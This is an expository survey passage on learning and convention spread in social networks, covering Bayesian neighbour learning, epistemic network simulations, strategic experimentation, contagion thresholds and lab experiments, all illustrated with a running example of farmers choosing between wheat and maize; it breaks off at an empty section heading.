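A soil test gives a farmer information whatever she plants. Without tests, farmers learn only from harvests, so a farmer who gives up a crop stops learning about it. Suppose everyone knows that wheat succeeds in half of all years, but maize is new to the district. Maize succeeds in 60% of years if it suits the soil and in 40% if it does not. Whether maize suits the soil never changes, but a single maize harvest is only weak evidence of whether it does, and a wheat harvest provides no evidence about it.

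If maize is the better crop but the first harvests fail, the farmers may all go back to wheat. They will then stay with wheat, because these farmers never tremble. There are also no payoff shocks, so the State never changes to make wheat the better crop. In most of the models below, everyone ends up on the same crop, and S is then the chance that it is the better one.

### Why everyone earns the same in the end

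*Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996; final version 1998) studies farmers who choose a crop every year. Each farmer sees the crops and harvests of certain others, again called neighbours, though in this model A may see B without B seeing A. The farmers are short-sighted, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

The farmers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but only from the harvests they see. A farmer who sees a neighbour persist with maize after three failures could guess that the neighbour has seen better harvests elsewhere. Bala and Goyal rule out such guesses to keep the model manageable.

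With the numbers above, each success multiplies the odds that maize is good by 0.6/0.4, or 3/2, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. A success and a failure cancel out, so only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters. The farmer plants maize as long as the odds are above 1.

Bala and Goyal prove that in a connected society, where a chain of observation leads from every farmer to every other, all farmers earn the same on average in the long run. The proof has four steps:

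1. Each farmer's belief settles down. A Bayesian expects the next piece of evidence to leave the belief unchanged on average, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with this property must converge.
2. A farmer who plants a crop infinitely often learns what it really pays, by the law of large numbers. In the long run the farmer therefore earns what he expects to earn.
3. If Anna sees Ben, she also learns what Ben's long-run crop pays. She would switch to it if it paid more than hers, so she must earn at least as much as Ben.
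4. A chain of observation leads from Anna to any other farmer, so she earns at least as much as each of them. The same is true of every other farmer, so they must all earn the same.

The theorem compares farmers only with one another. If all of them go back to wheat, they all earn 1/2 and the theorem holds, even if maize would have paid 0.6. Step 2 applies only to crops that someone keeps planting, so it doesn't apply to maize here.

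This can always happen in a finite district, because even the most optimistic farmer would give up on maize after enough failures, and there is some chance that every maize harvest in the district fails for that long. A larger district is more likely to include a lucky farmer, but whether the chance of universal failure vanishes as the district grows depends on who watches whom.

### A few farmers whom everyone watches

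Suppose the farmers live along an endless road, and each sees the harvests of the farmers on either side. Everyone also sees the harvests of six famous farmers. Bala and Goyal call such a group the Royal Family. Maize is the better crop, and everyone starts 70% confident of this, so they all plant it in the first year.

With probability 0.4^6, or about 0.4%, all six famous farmers have a bad harvest. Consider the luckiest farmers elsewhere, who succeed themselves and see both neighbours succeed. Six failures against three successes leave a difference of three failures, and the odds fall from 7/3 to

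(7/3) × (2/3)³ ≈ 0.69.

They now think maize has about a 41% chance of being the better crop, so they plant wheat. Nobody has seen stronger evidence for maize than they have, so everybody else switches to wheat permanently too, even though infinitely many farmers have just had a good maize harvest.

(Bala and Goyal's own example has five famous farmers. Their argument then requires everyone to start below about 69% confidence, because five failures and three successes would leave a farmer who started at 70% just barely in favour of maize.)

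In general the risk is at least 0.4%, but on this endless road it is exactly 0.4%. If even one of the six succeeds in the first year, the luckiest farmers keep planting maize. Because there are infinitely many farmers, some will keep succeeding for long enough to outweigh anything the famous six experience later.

A larger Royal Family is not always safer. The chance of a collapse in the first year is about 2% with twenty famous farmers, because there are many more ways for their failures to outnumber their successes by six. With two hundred, the chance is below 0.1%, because a sample that large is rarely so misleading.

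Without a Royal Family that everyone watches, the farmers on the endless road are certain to settle on maize. Adding links to the Royal Family gives everyone more information in the first year but leaves the district worse off.

### Local independence

The Royal Family does harm because everyone sees the same unlucky results. Bala and Goyal call two farmers locally independent if they observe no one in common, where each farmer also observes himself. On a road without famous farmers, any two farmers at least three places apart are locally independent.

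Consider one such farmer, who sees three maize fields including his own. On any one field, the number of failures never exceeds the number of successes with probability 1 − 0.4/0.6, or 1/3. All three fields do this well with probability 1/27, and the farmer then keeps planting maize forever. (If a neighbour gives up maize because of bad news from further away, the record of that field merely stops.) If there are m locally independent farmers, the chance that none of them sticks with maize is at most

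(1 − 1/27)^m.

If even one farmer sticks with maize, all the others must end up on maize too, because everyone earns the same in the long run. On a ring of 300 farmers, m is 100 and the chance that they don't all settle on maize is at most 2.3%. With 600 farmers the chance is at most 0.05%, and on an endless road it is zero. The true risk is smaller, since a farmer who starts at 70% can stick with maize through a few more failures than this calculation allows.

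In general, the theorem requires infinitely many locally independent farmers who initially favour the better crop strongly enough and who each have fewer neighbours than some fixed limit. A Royal Family violates local independence because any two farmers then observe somebody in common. Bala and Goyal also simulated rings of different sizes and found that the chance of settling on the wrong crop falls roughly exponentially with the number of farmers, consistent with the formula.

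A district with a Royal Family can still avoid settling on the worse action in other ways. If starting beliefs vary without limit, then for any run of bad news some farmer will be confident enough to ignore it. If a single harvest can sometimes be almost conclusive, some farmers outside the Royal Family will see evidence strong enough to outweigh the family's failures.

The farmers on the road may take a long time to agree. In another simulation, Bala and Goyal placed 400 farmers on a square grid, where each saw the eight surrounding plots. The new crop succeeded 55% of the time and the old one 50%. Three farmers tried the new crop at first. By period 25, one had given it up and clusters had formed around the other two. About 15% of farmers grew the new crop at period 50, 41% at period 100 and nearly all at period 200. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, similar to the one Griliches found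 for hybrid corn in the United States.

Two equally good crops may both survive. Suppose each of two groups has ten farmers who all see one another, and both crops succeed 75% of the time. One group starts on wheat and the other on maize. Bala and Goyal prove that both crops can last forever if no more than three farmers in each group see the other group. These farmers see many more fields of their own crop than of the other, so favorable evidence about their own usually accumulates faster. If all twenty farmers see one another, one of the crops certainly dies out.

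### Rings, wheels and complete graphs

Assuming an endless road makes proofs easier. Zollman instead studied small groups in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applying the model to scientists who choose between an established treatment and a new one.

The paper opens with four researchers who give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. The last two try it. The treatment is better, but each of their experiments has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way. There is a 16% chance that both do. If that happens and all four researchers share the results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%, and the group drops the treatment. If she had seen only her own result, she would still have been 56% confident and would have run another experiment.

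Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers on three networks. In the ring, each researcher sees one colleague on either side. The wheel adds a researcher at the hub, who sees everyone and whom everyone sees. In the complete graph, everyone sees everyone. The established treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the researchers know only that the new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. Each researcher starts with a random probability that the new treatment is better, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. In each round, every researcher gives the treatment she prefers to 1,000 patients. A run ends when everyone is using the established treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

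In 10,000 runs of each version, researchers found the better treatment most often on the ring, less often on the wheel and least often on the complete graph. With ten researchers, they found it about 97% of the time on the ring and about 89% on the complete graph.

The figure for the complete graph follows from a short calculation, which is not in Zollman's paper. All the researchers see the same evidence, so the last to give up is the one who started with the highest belief, b. She gives up if the evidence against the new treatment ever reaches odds of b/(1 − b) to 1. When a treatment is in fact better, the chance that the evidence ever favours the opposite conclusion by k to 1 is at most 1/k, and close to 1/k if each batch of data is weak. So the group fails with probability of about (1 − b)/b. Averaged over the random starting beliefs of n researchers, this is roughly

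1/(n − 1),

which gives a success rate of 80% for six researchers, 89% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Adding researchers to a complete graph helps because the most optimistic of them is likely to be more stubborn.

On the ring, researchers see different results, so a single run of bad ones cannot discourage everyone. A researcher who has seen three bad batches may give up while others further round the ring continue, and their results can later persuade her to resume. But learning is slower on the ring, where each researcher learns from at most three batches per round, compared with up to ten in a complete graph of ten. As the group grows, learning speeds up on the complete graph and slows down on the ring.

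Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. In networks of six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and groups with fewer links were more reliable. Unequal numbers of links made no difference, so a Royal Family in a small group does harm mainly by adding links rather than by concentrating them on a few people. Removing any one link would have disconnected four of the five most reliable networks. The fastest networks were complete or nearly complete.

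All these results assume that the new treatment is better. If it is worse, every connected network eventually abandons it, because anyone who keeps using it learns that it is worse. A sparse network then has no advantage in reliability and takes longer to stop giving patients the worse treatment. A group that expects most new treatments to be worse should therefore value sparse networks less than Zollman's success rates suggest.

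In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman let researchers consider every possible success rate for the new treatment instead of only two, and again found that sparse networks were more reliable. Researchers who start with stronger opinions can have a similar effect, because they take longer to persuade, so both treatments stay in use longer.

### How often sparse links help

A difference of 0.1 percentage points is very hard to detect. Even in a batch of 1,000 patients, the better treatment looks better only 51% of the time, worse 46% of the time and equally good otherwise. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with larger differences, other batch sizes and groups of up to 100, again with at least 10,000 runs for each setting.

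For ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points when the new treatment works 51% of the time. The advantage disappears when the treatment works 52.5% of the time or more. At 52.5%, a batch's results favor the new treatment about 94% of the time, and the complete graph, like the ring, hardly ever fails. Zollman had written that the ranking of the three networks stays the same whatever the difference between the treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse in this model, but they found no difference between the networks over most of the range they tested.

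Larger groups also gain less from having fewer links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete graph settles on the better action 99.12% of the time and takes 20 rounds on average. The ring does so 100% of the time but takes 1,977 rounds. Few research fields would accept taking about 100 times as long to eliminate a 0.88% chance of error.

Smaller batches increase the ring's advantage because short runs of data are more often misleading. Sparse links therefore help most when groups are small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. But when the options are nearly equal, the loss from a wrong choice is small. A group that settles on a treatment that works 50% of the time instead of one that works 50.1% of the time loses one success per thousand patients. A larger difference between the options makes a wrong choice more harmful, but also makes it rare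 in every network.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that Zollman's model describes what might happen in real communities, but that nobody knows which communities resemble it closely enough. They also point out that a group can reduce errors in other ways, without the delay. In their simulations, larger batches and larger groups both have this effect.

The result can reverse if researchers sometimes experiment against their own judgement. In a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), eight researchers usually choose the option with the better record but try the other with a fixed probability. Rings do better than complete graphs when this probability is 5%, but worse when it is 35%. At the higher rate, researchers keep trying both options anyway, so sharing all the results does no harm. Here too, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the networks differ little once one option is clearly better.

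Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare network density with community size, the strength of starting beliefs, weak ties and learning methods that adapt over time. They conclude that cutting links is only one of several ways to keep a community from settling too early on a bad theory. In a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) now also writes that there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief, and that very different networks may be best for different learning problems.

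### Farmers who look ahead

The farmers and researchers described so far never try an option just to learn about it. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn 2022; final version 2024) studies people who do. They can also leave the trying to others, which is more attractive in a dense network.

In the model, a new crop is either good or bad. While a farmer plants a good crop, successes arrive at random at rate 1. A bad crop never succeeds, so one success proves that the crop is good. Planting costs c per unit of time, each success pays x, and farmers discount the future at rate r. Neighbours see each other's successes but not whether anyone is planting. A farmer who knows that the crop is good expects future profits worth y = (x − c)/r.

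For example, let c = 1, x = 2 and r = 0.1 per year, so that y = 10, and suppose everyone starts with a belief of 40% that the crop is good. A short-sighted farmer would never try it, because the expected return of 0.4 × 2 is less than the cost of 1. A farmer who looks ahead also counts the future profits that a success would open up. After planting alone for a time t without success, this farmer's belief is

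0.4e^(−t) / (0.4e^(−t) + 0.6).

The best policy is always to plant at first and to stop at some fixed time if nobody has succeeded. Suppose that, if the crop is good, the neighbours will bring news of it at a steady rate b from then on. The farmer then stops when the belief p falls to the point where

p × (x + ry/(r + b)) = c.

With no neighbours, b is 0 and the farmer stops at p = 1/12, after about two years. If the crop is good, there is an 86% chance of a success by then. With neighbours, b is higher and the farmer stops sooner, because he or she can wait for their news without experimenting. Their lack of success so far also lowers p, which reduces experimentation further.

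In a complete graph, these effects cancel any advantage a larger group has in discovering a good crop. The farmers try the crop for a combined two years, the same as one farmer alone. With a thousand farmers, each plants it for less than a day before stopping, and a good crop still goes undiscovered 14% of the time. The farmers do benefit from sharing the cost of the trial and learning the results at once.

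An endless road has the opposite problem. If each farmer sees only the next one along, everyone plants for about five months. Somebody further along is certain to discover a good crop, but the news travels slowly from field to field.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find better results in networks between these extremes. In one family of networks, a few core farmers see everyone, while the rest see only the core. The core is a small group of go-betweens, unlike the town in Acemoglu and colleagues' star network, where most people live. The table applies Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's formulas to the example, for a very large number of farmers. Value is the worst-off farmer's expected discounted payoff.

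| Who sees whom | Chance that a good crop is discovered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 86% for each farmer | 2.47 |
| Endless road, each sees the next farmer | 100% | 3.36 |
| Core of one | 100% | 3.65 |
| Core of two | 99.75% | 3.80 |
| Large core, but a tiny share of all farmers | 95% | 3.80 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 86% | 3.45 |

As the core grows, discovery becomes less likely, while value rises, levels off and then falls. The highest value, 3.80, is also the most that the worst-off farmer can get in equilibrium on any network. Somebody has to be willing to try the crop, and a farmer who tries it from the start can expect at most p(x + y) − c = 0.4 × 12 − 1 = 3.80.

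With a core of one, the outer farmers get news slowly enough that each still plants for about six weeks. This produces more information than the district needs, at a cost to each farmer. With a core of two, the outer farmers are only just willing to try the crop, and each does so only for a moment, but there are so many of them that somebody almost certainly succeeds. A larger core spreads news faster, but there is less news to spread, and in this range the two effects cancel exactly.

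When farmers start out too pessimistic to plant for immediate profit, as in this example, almost no network with a core achieves both certain discovery and the highest value. Random networks can achieve both. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn study networks where everyone has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours, as the population grows without limit. Value reaches its maximum if the number of neighbours also grows without limit but remains a vanishing share of the population. Discovery stays certain as long as the number of neighbours grows no faster than a certain multiple of the logarithm of the population, about 1.95 in the example. For a million farmers, that would mean roughly 27 neighbours each. News then takes about half a year to spread, which is just long enough to make trying the crop worthwhile.

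Manso and Pourbabaee (2024), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, find a similar conflict in a different model. Better connections spread knowledge faster but can tempt people to rely on others' experiments, and under some conditions everyone ends up doing the same thing and welfare falls. In Zollman's simulations, researchers always try what they believe is best, and sparse links protect them from all being misled by the same unlucky results. Farmers who look ahead instead need sparse links because they would otherwise wait for someone else to experiment first. Larger batches of data would solve the researchers' problem but not the farmers', since a farmer who expects others to produce conclusive evidence has even more reason to wait.

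## Payoffs from matching neighbours: how fast a better convention spreads

Suppose every farmer in the district knows that maize is better than wheat and always will be. They may still all grow wheat if a crop pays only when the neighbours grow it too, for example because they have to share a harvester that works for only one crop.

Suppose two neighbours earn 2 each if they both grow maize, 1 each if they both grow wheat, and nothing if they grow different crops. This is a coordination game, and a crop that everyone grows because everyone else does is a convention. Farmers now earn only the network payoff, and they have nothing left to learn.

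A farmer with d neighbours, k of whom grow maize, earns 2k from maize or d − k from wheat. Maize pays more if k is greater than d/3, so a farmer switches once more than a third of the neighbours have. (If the two crops would pay the same, the farmer keeps the present one.)

On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a farmer will plant maize if at least one neighbour does. Two adjacent farmers who plant maize both keep it, and the farmers on either side switch, then the next two, and so on. If everyone chooses once a season, all the farmers on a ring of 100 grow maize after 49 seasons.

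In a complete graph of 100, each farmer has 99 neighbours and switches only if at least 34 of them grow maize. If 33 farmers plant it, the rest earn 66 from either crop, so they stay with wheat. If 34 do, everyone else switches in the next season. Each farmer then earns 198, compared with 99 when everyone grows wheat, but no farmer can bring about this change by switching alone.

### Cohesive groups

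Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asks when an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population in which everyone repeatedly chooses the best reply to their neighbours' last actions. The answer depends on the network's contagion threshold, which is the largest share of adopting neighbours that people can require before switching while still letting some finite group convert everyone. In the maize example, farmers switch once just over a third of their neighbours have done so.

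On an endless road the threshold is 1/2, so maize spreads. On an endless square grid, where each farmer has four neighbours, the threshold is only 1/4. A farmer on the grid needs two maize-growing neighbours to switch, but a farmer just outside the straight edge of a block of maize has only one. The maize therefore fills the smallest rectangle around the first adopters and stops.

More links can help the better convention spread. If each farmer on the grid also counts the four diagonal plots as neighbours, the threshold rises to 3/8. A farmer beside the middle of a straight edge then has three maize growers among eight neighbours, which is more than a third, and a block of nine farmers is enough to convert the whole grid.

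No network has a threshold above 1/2. If farmers switch to maize only when more than half of their neighbours grow it, each farmer who switches has more links to maize growers than to wheat growers, so each switch reduces the number of links between the two groups. A finite starting group has a finite number of these links, so the spread has to end.

Morris finds that the threshold reaches its maximum of 1/2 when interaction is sufficiently uniform and the number of people within k steps of anyone does not grow exponentially with k. A network that keeps branching, like a family tree, fails the second condition. If everyone in such a network has four neighbours, each farmer just outside a connected group of maize growers has only one neighbour in the group, so maize stops spreading at once.

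Maize can also stop at a cohesive group, one whose members have most of their links to each other. In the example, a group in which everyone has at least two-thirds of their neighbours inside never switches, because maize growers outside can never make up more than a third of any member's neighbours. If a village has 30 households who are all neighbours of one another, and each also has up to 14 contacts elsewhere, the village keeps growing wheat even when all those contacts grow maize, but it switches if each household has 15 such contacts.

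Only such groups can stop maize from spreading. If the first adopters keep growing maize but the spread stops, everyone still growing wheat must have at least two-thirds of their neighbours also growing wheat, so they form a cohesive group.

### How mistakes select a convention

If farmers sometimes make mistakes, any convention can be displaced. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) used such mistakes, or trembles, to predict which convention will last, and Acemoglu and colleagues took the idea of trembles from them. In a coordination game, everyone may already know the State, so a mistake matters only because it changes what the neighbours can earn.

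In the complete graph of 100, it takes 34 simultaneous mistakes to move everyone from wheat to maize and 67 to move them back. If each farmer independently makes a mistake with a small probability m, the switch to maize has a probability of roughly m^34 and the switch back roughly m^67, apart from constant factors. As m goes to 0, the probability of switching back becomes negligible compared with that of switching to maize, so the population spends almost all its time on maize. A convention is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends on it stays above zero in this limit.

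Mistakes lead a population to the safer convention, which may not be the better one. Suppose instead that maize pays 3 if the neighbour also grows it and nothing otherwise, while wheat pays 2 whatever the neighbour grows. Everyone would be best off growing maize. But against a neighbour who is equally likely to grow either crop, maize earns 1.5 on average and wheat earns 2, which is why game theorists call wheat the risk-dominant choice. It now takes only 34 mistakes to move the population from maize to wheat and 67 to move it back, so in the long run everyone grows wheat. On a ring, two adjacent wheat growers would be enough to convert everyone to wheat.

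In the original example, where maize is both better and safer, the long-run outcome may still be too far off to matter. If each farmer in the complete graph makes a mistake in 5% of seasons, the average wait for 34 mistakes in one season is about 8 × 10^18 seasons. On a ring of 100, two adjacent farmers make a mistake together in about one season in five, and maize then takes around 50 seasons to spread around the ring. On a larger ring, maize starts spreading from several places at once, so the wait does not keep growing with the number of farmers.

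Ellison (1993) compared a complete graph with a circle on which people interact with everyone up to a certain distance away. He found that convergence is very slow on the complete graph and very fast on the circle. He concluded that the convention depends on history when everyone interacts with everyone, but can depend on mistakes when people interact with a few neighbours.

The difference would be just as large if payoff shocks changed which convention was better. If that happened every few centuries, farmers on the ring could use the better convention most of the time. Farmers in the complete graph would keep the one they started with, and S would be about 1/2.

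### Why nearby links are faster than random ones

Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008), published in 2010 as *The Spread of Innovations in Social Networks*, extends Ellison's comparison to networks in general. In its main model, bigger mistakes are rarer. The odds that a farmer makes a choice that loses x are e^(−bx) to 1, where a large b means little noise.

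To estimate the wait, suppose that the farmers switch to maize one at a time, and keep a running total of what each one loses or gains at the moment of switching. Choose the order that keeps the peak of this total, L, as low as possible. When b is large, the wait is roughly e^(bL). (In some networks one part holds up the rest, and L must then be worked out for that part.)

On the ring, the first farmer to switch loses 2. The next has one neighbour on each crop and gains 1, as does nearly everyone after that. L is therefore 2, however many farmers there are. In the complete graph of 100, the first farmer loses 99, the second 96 and the third 93, and losses total 1,683 before anyone gains. This total grows with the square of the population.

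The complete graph is slow partly because everyone has so many neighbours, but a network can be slow even when everyone has few. If each farmer has four neighbours chosen at random from the whole district, L grows in proportion to the population and the wait grows exponentially. Almost any group of maize growers in such a network has many links to wheat growers, so early adopters keep losing money until a large part of the district has switched to maize. On a ring or a grid, most of a group's links can be between its own members, and L stays below a fixed limit.

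On a grid where each farmer has four neighbours, a rectangle of maize never grows without mistakes. But if a farmer beside one edge plants maize by mistake, the next farmer along that edge has two maize-growing neighbours and switches to maize. The rest of the row switches in the same way, which makes the rectangle one row larger. Once the rectangle is big enough, it grows faster than mistakes shrink it.

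Long links can undo this advantage. Montanari and Saberi add long links to a grid and vary how quickly these links become rarer with distance. If they become rarer slowly, and maize is not too much better than wheat, the wait for maize to spread again grows exponentially with the population. If they become rarer quickly, maize spreads much as it does on a plain grid, until small, tightly connected groups slow it near the end.

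### Enough noise makes every network fast

These waits are exponential because mistakes are assumed to be very rare. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2012; final version 2014) keep the amount of noise fixed and find that a sufficiently better convention spreads fast on every network without isolated members. A payoff over 83% higher than the old convention's is enough if people choose the new convention at least 5% of the time when none of their neighbours has it.

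Maize pays 100% more than wheat, so the example qualifies. When a share x of a farmer's neighbours grow maize, the farmer chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^(b(1 − 3x))).

With b = 2.94, this is 5% at x = 0. In a large complete graph where everyone chooses once a season, 5% of farmers plant maize in the first season. In the second, each farmer sees that 5% of the others grew it and chooses it with probability 7.6%. The share rises slowly at first, to 9.3% in the third season and 10.7% in the fourth, and passes one-half in the fourteenth.

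With a constant mistake rate of 5%, the complete graph of 100 farmers took 8 × 10^18 seasons. A farmer who sees 20% of the others growing maize is then no more likely to try it than one who sees none, so mistakes don't build up from one season to the next. Kreindler and Young's model starts with the same mistake rate, but every adopter makes the next one a little more likely. If the starting rate is only 1%, the share of maize growers in their model settles at about 1.2% and stays there for a very long time.

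Kreindler and Young prove their result for every network by working out the worst case. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and 30% of farmers grow maize, then on average 30% of a farmer's neighbours grow it. The network affects only how much that share varies from farmer to farmer, so they find the variation that leads the fewest farmers to choose maize. In the example, even in this worst case, the share choosing maize exceeds the share already growing it by at least about 0.55 percentage points until half the district has switched. By their formulas, the expected time to reach one-half is then less than about 76 choices per farmer. If some farmers have more neighbours than others, the limit is about 181, and farmers with more neighbours count for more towards the one-half.

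Kreindler and Young also consider a communication technology that is twice as good as the old one, among people who reconsider once a week and at first make the best choice nine times out of ten. The technology becomes widely used in less than seven months, whatever the network. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) extend this kind of time limit to one-way links and to several competing innovations.

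This is consistent with Montanari and Saberi's results, which describe what happens as noise vanishes. Kreindler and Young stress that their limit is a worst case and that the better convention spreads faster on some networks, such as rings. Which result applies depends on how often people depart from the best reply, and why. Kreindler and Young count errors, experiments and private reasons for preferring one action as noise, but they draw each person's noise afresh every period. A farmer who always dislikes maize does not fit this assumption, and a group of such farmers could resist it for much longer.

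### The dispute over long ties

A convention may need more than a single weak tie to spread, unlike the job tips and rumours that Granovetter discussed. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call a behaviour a complex contagion if people need to see it in more than one contact before they adopt it. They argue that long ties, which join people with few or no contacts in common, can slow or stop the spread of such behaviour.

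In a ring of 1,000 farmers, each linked to the two nearest on either side, a farmer switches to maize once at least two of the four neighbours grow it. If two adjacent farmers start growing maize, the next farmer in each direction is linked to both, so maize spreads round the ring in 499 rounds. Now suppose two links between adjacent farmers, in different parts of the ring, are replaced with long ones. The farmer just beyond each missing link has only one nearby neighbour growing maize, and so does the farmer after that. Maize stops at both places unless a long link supplies the second maize-growing neighbour.

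*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018; final version 2024) changes one assumption by letting people with only one adopting neighbour adopt with a small probability q in each round. Those with two still adopt for certain. This is closer to field studies, which find that many people adopt after seeing a single contact do so.

In this network, adjacent people on the ring keep their links, and random long links, about two per person, replace all the others. The behaviour reaches everybody only with noise, which lets a stretch of adopters grow slowly along the ring, one person at a time. Once the stretch is long enough, two of its random links probably lead to the same distant person, who then adopts for certain. In a population of n, this takes a stretch of about √(n/2) people, or about 22 out of 1,000, for the same reason that two people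 in a small crowd often share a birthday. New stretches then start all over the ring.

Eckles and colleagues prove that the time to reach everyone is almost certainly less than

(4√n/q)(log log n)²

when n is large. On the original ring it is at least about n/4, even if everyone with a single adopting neighbour adopts at once. The rewired network is therefore faster in large populations if q is well above 1/√n. In simulations with 1,000 people, where a single contact could also persuade someone over a long link, q had to be only about 0.7%.

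Centola and Macy had also tried noise, and still found long ties to be a handicap. In their model, people reconsidered in every round and could drop the behaviour, so those who had adopted it after seeing only one contact adopt usually gave it up. The proof by Eckles and colleagues requires adopters to persist, allowing them to drop out only with a probability far below 1/√n per round.

In the maize game, a farmer at the end of an expanding stretch of maize farms has one maize-growing neighbour out of four, and would earn 2 from maize but 3 from wheat. A farmer who can easily switch back next season will do so, and the stretch shrinks faster than it grows. If the farmer has bought a maize harvester and cannot resell it, the stretch survives. Long ties therefore speed up the spread of conventions that are costly to abandon. For conventions that people can drop at any time, the results of Centola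 and Macy and of Montanari and Saberi are the better guide.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated the spread on real networks, including those of 175 Chinese villages and 40 American colleges, with q at 5%. Rewiring a tenth of the links at random sped up the spread on average in every set of networks. Adding random links helped more than adding links between people who already had a contact in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random helped more than adding 25% more between people with a shared contact. Adopters in these simulations never gave the behaviour up.

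In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked 399 participants to choose between a sure 100 points and a draw from an urn that paid 300 points or nothing. Each participant made a separate choice for each number of peers, from zero to four, who had chosen the urn. When the urn was attractive and all its contents were visible, 83% of participants needed at most one peer to have chosen it before they did too. When half of the contents were hidden, only 36% did.

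Lazzaro and colleagues then ran simulations with these measured requirements. Long ties increased the final number of adopters for the attractive urns but made no difference for the unattractive ones, which hardly spread on any network. However, the participants were using their peers' choices as information about the urn and earned nothing extra for matching them. In a coordination game, the first adopter in a neighbourhood loses money, so fewer people might be willing to go first.

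### When ties concentrate on a few people

Persuading the best-connected farmers first is one way to change a district's convention. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) argue in *The Influence “Paradox”* that this works less well the more a network's ties concentrate on a few people. The subtitle, *When More Network Ties Lead to Less Change*, is a little misleading, because their simulations hold the total number of ties fixed and vary only how unequally people share them.

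In the first simulation, 100 people have an average of seven ties each, and a person adopts once 15% of their contacts have. The ten best-connected people adopt first. Everyone eventually adopts when ties are random, but only slightly more than half do when ties are highly concentrated. A person with seven contacts needs two of them to adopt, because one is only 14%. A very well-connected person reaches many others but counts as only one adopter for each, and in a concentrated network those others have fewer ties to each other through which to find a second. Hsiao and Christakis describe this spread as wide but shallow.

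The effect is stronger when people require a larger share of their contacts to adopt the convention before they do, up to the point where nothing spreads. When they require only a very small share, concentration can instead increase the advantage of starting with the best-connected people rather than with a random group. This fits the older finding that diseases and computer viruses, which need only one contact to spread, move easily through hubs.

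Hsiao and Christakis also reanalyse a field trial in Honduras that promoted chlorine for drinking water and multivitamins. For each product, the trial started with the most popular 5% of people in nine villages. Fewer people took up chlorine in villages where the measure of concentration was higher. For multivitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly positive, mainly because of one village. Hsiao and Christakis treat chlorine as the product that needs more social support, largely because fewer people adopted it, but adoption could be lower for other reasons.

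The measure of concentration has a more serious problem. They fit a curve to each village in which the share of people with x ties is proportional to x^(−a), and treat a larger a as more concentration. But a larger a means that people with very many ties are rarer, so ties should be less concentrated, at least among villages whose curves start from the same number of ties. If the analysis used the villages' values of a unchanged, the chlorine result is the opposite of the one they report. The simulations do not have this problem, because they set concentration through a different parameter, how strongly new ties favour people who already have many.

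## Evidence from groups of people

Most of the models so far fix in advance how people respond to what they see. Experiments can show how people actually respond, but their results conflict. Fast networks did better in some experiments, and slow or partly separated networks did better in others. Most of the experiments also differ from the choice between wheat and maize, because participants search among many possible answers, good ones are hard to find, and the best one stays the same throughout.

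### Easy and hard searches

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, arranged people in a laboratory into networks and had them guess numbers. Each guess earned a score, and participants saw their neighbours' guesses and scores as well as their own, but did not know how the score depended on the number. If the score has one peak, people can find it by moving towards numbers that score better, but if it has several, a group can settle on a low peak and never notice a higher one.

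The networks included a complete graph, a lattice in which people saw only those near them, and a small world, which is a lattice with a few long links. With a single peak, groups on the complete graph found the best answer fastest. With several peaks, the small world did best, but when the highest peak was narrow and hard to find, the lattice did. In general, the more exploration a problem needed, the more local cliques helped compared with long links.

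In another of their experiments, two answers were equally good, but group members still tended to converge on similar ones. This did them no harm because the scores never changed. Farmers who converge like this, however, lose their only way of detecting a change in the State.

Lazer and Friedman (2007) had already reached a similar conclusion about hard problems in a simulation study, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Their agents look for the best combination of many choices, where the value of each choice depends on the others. For example, a farmer may have to decide whether to plough, sow early, irrigate and so on. A farmer who changes one thing at a time can get stuck with a method that no single change improves, although a very different method would do better.

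Each agent copies its most successful contact if that contact is doing better, and otherwise tries a small change to its own method. On a complete graph, everyone soon copies the same fairly good method and the search ends early. On a lattice, methods spread slowly, so neighbourhoods have time to develop different ones, and the long-run result is better. Lazer and Friedman concluded that groups do worse in the long run on more efficient networks, which spread information faster.

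Mason and Watts (2012) tested Lazer and Friedman's result with people in *Collaborative learning in networks* and found the opposite. In 256 web-based experiments, groups of 16 drilled for oil on a map with one high peak and many lower ones. Each participant saw where three others had drilled and what they had earned. The eight networks differed only in who those three were, and therefore in how many steps information needed to cross the group. The groups did better than people who searched alone. Efficient networks, where information needed fewer steps, did better than inefficient ones, even though Lazer and Friedman's result suggests that this kind of map should favour inefficient networks. Participants in efficient networks also explored more, whereas in the simulation the fast spread of information had cut exploration short.

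### Pairs that exchange visitors

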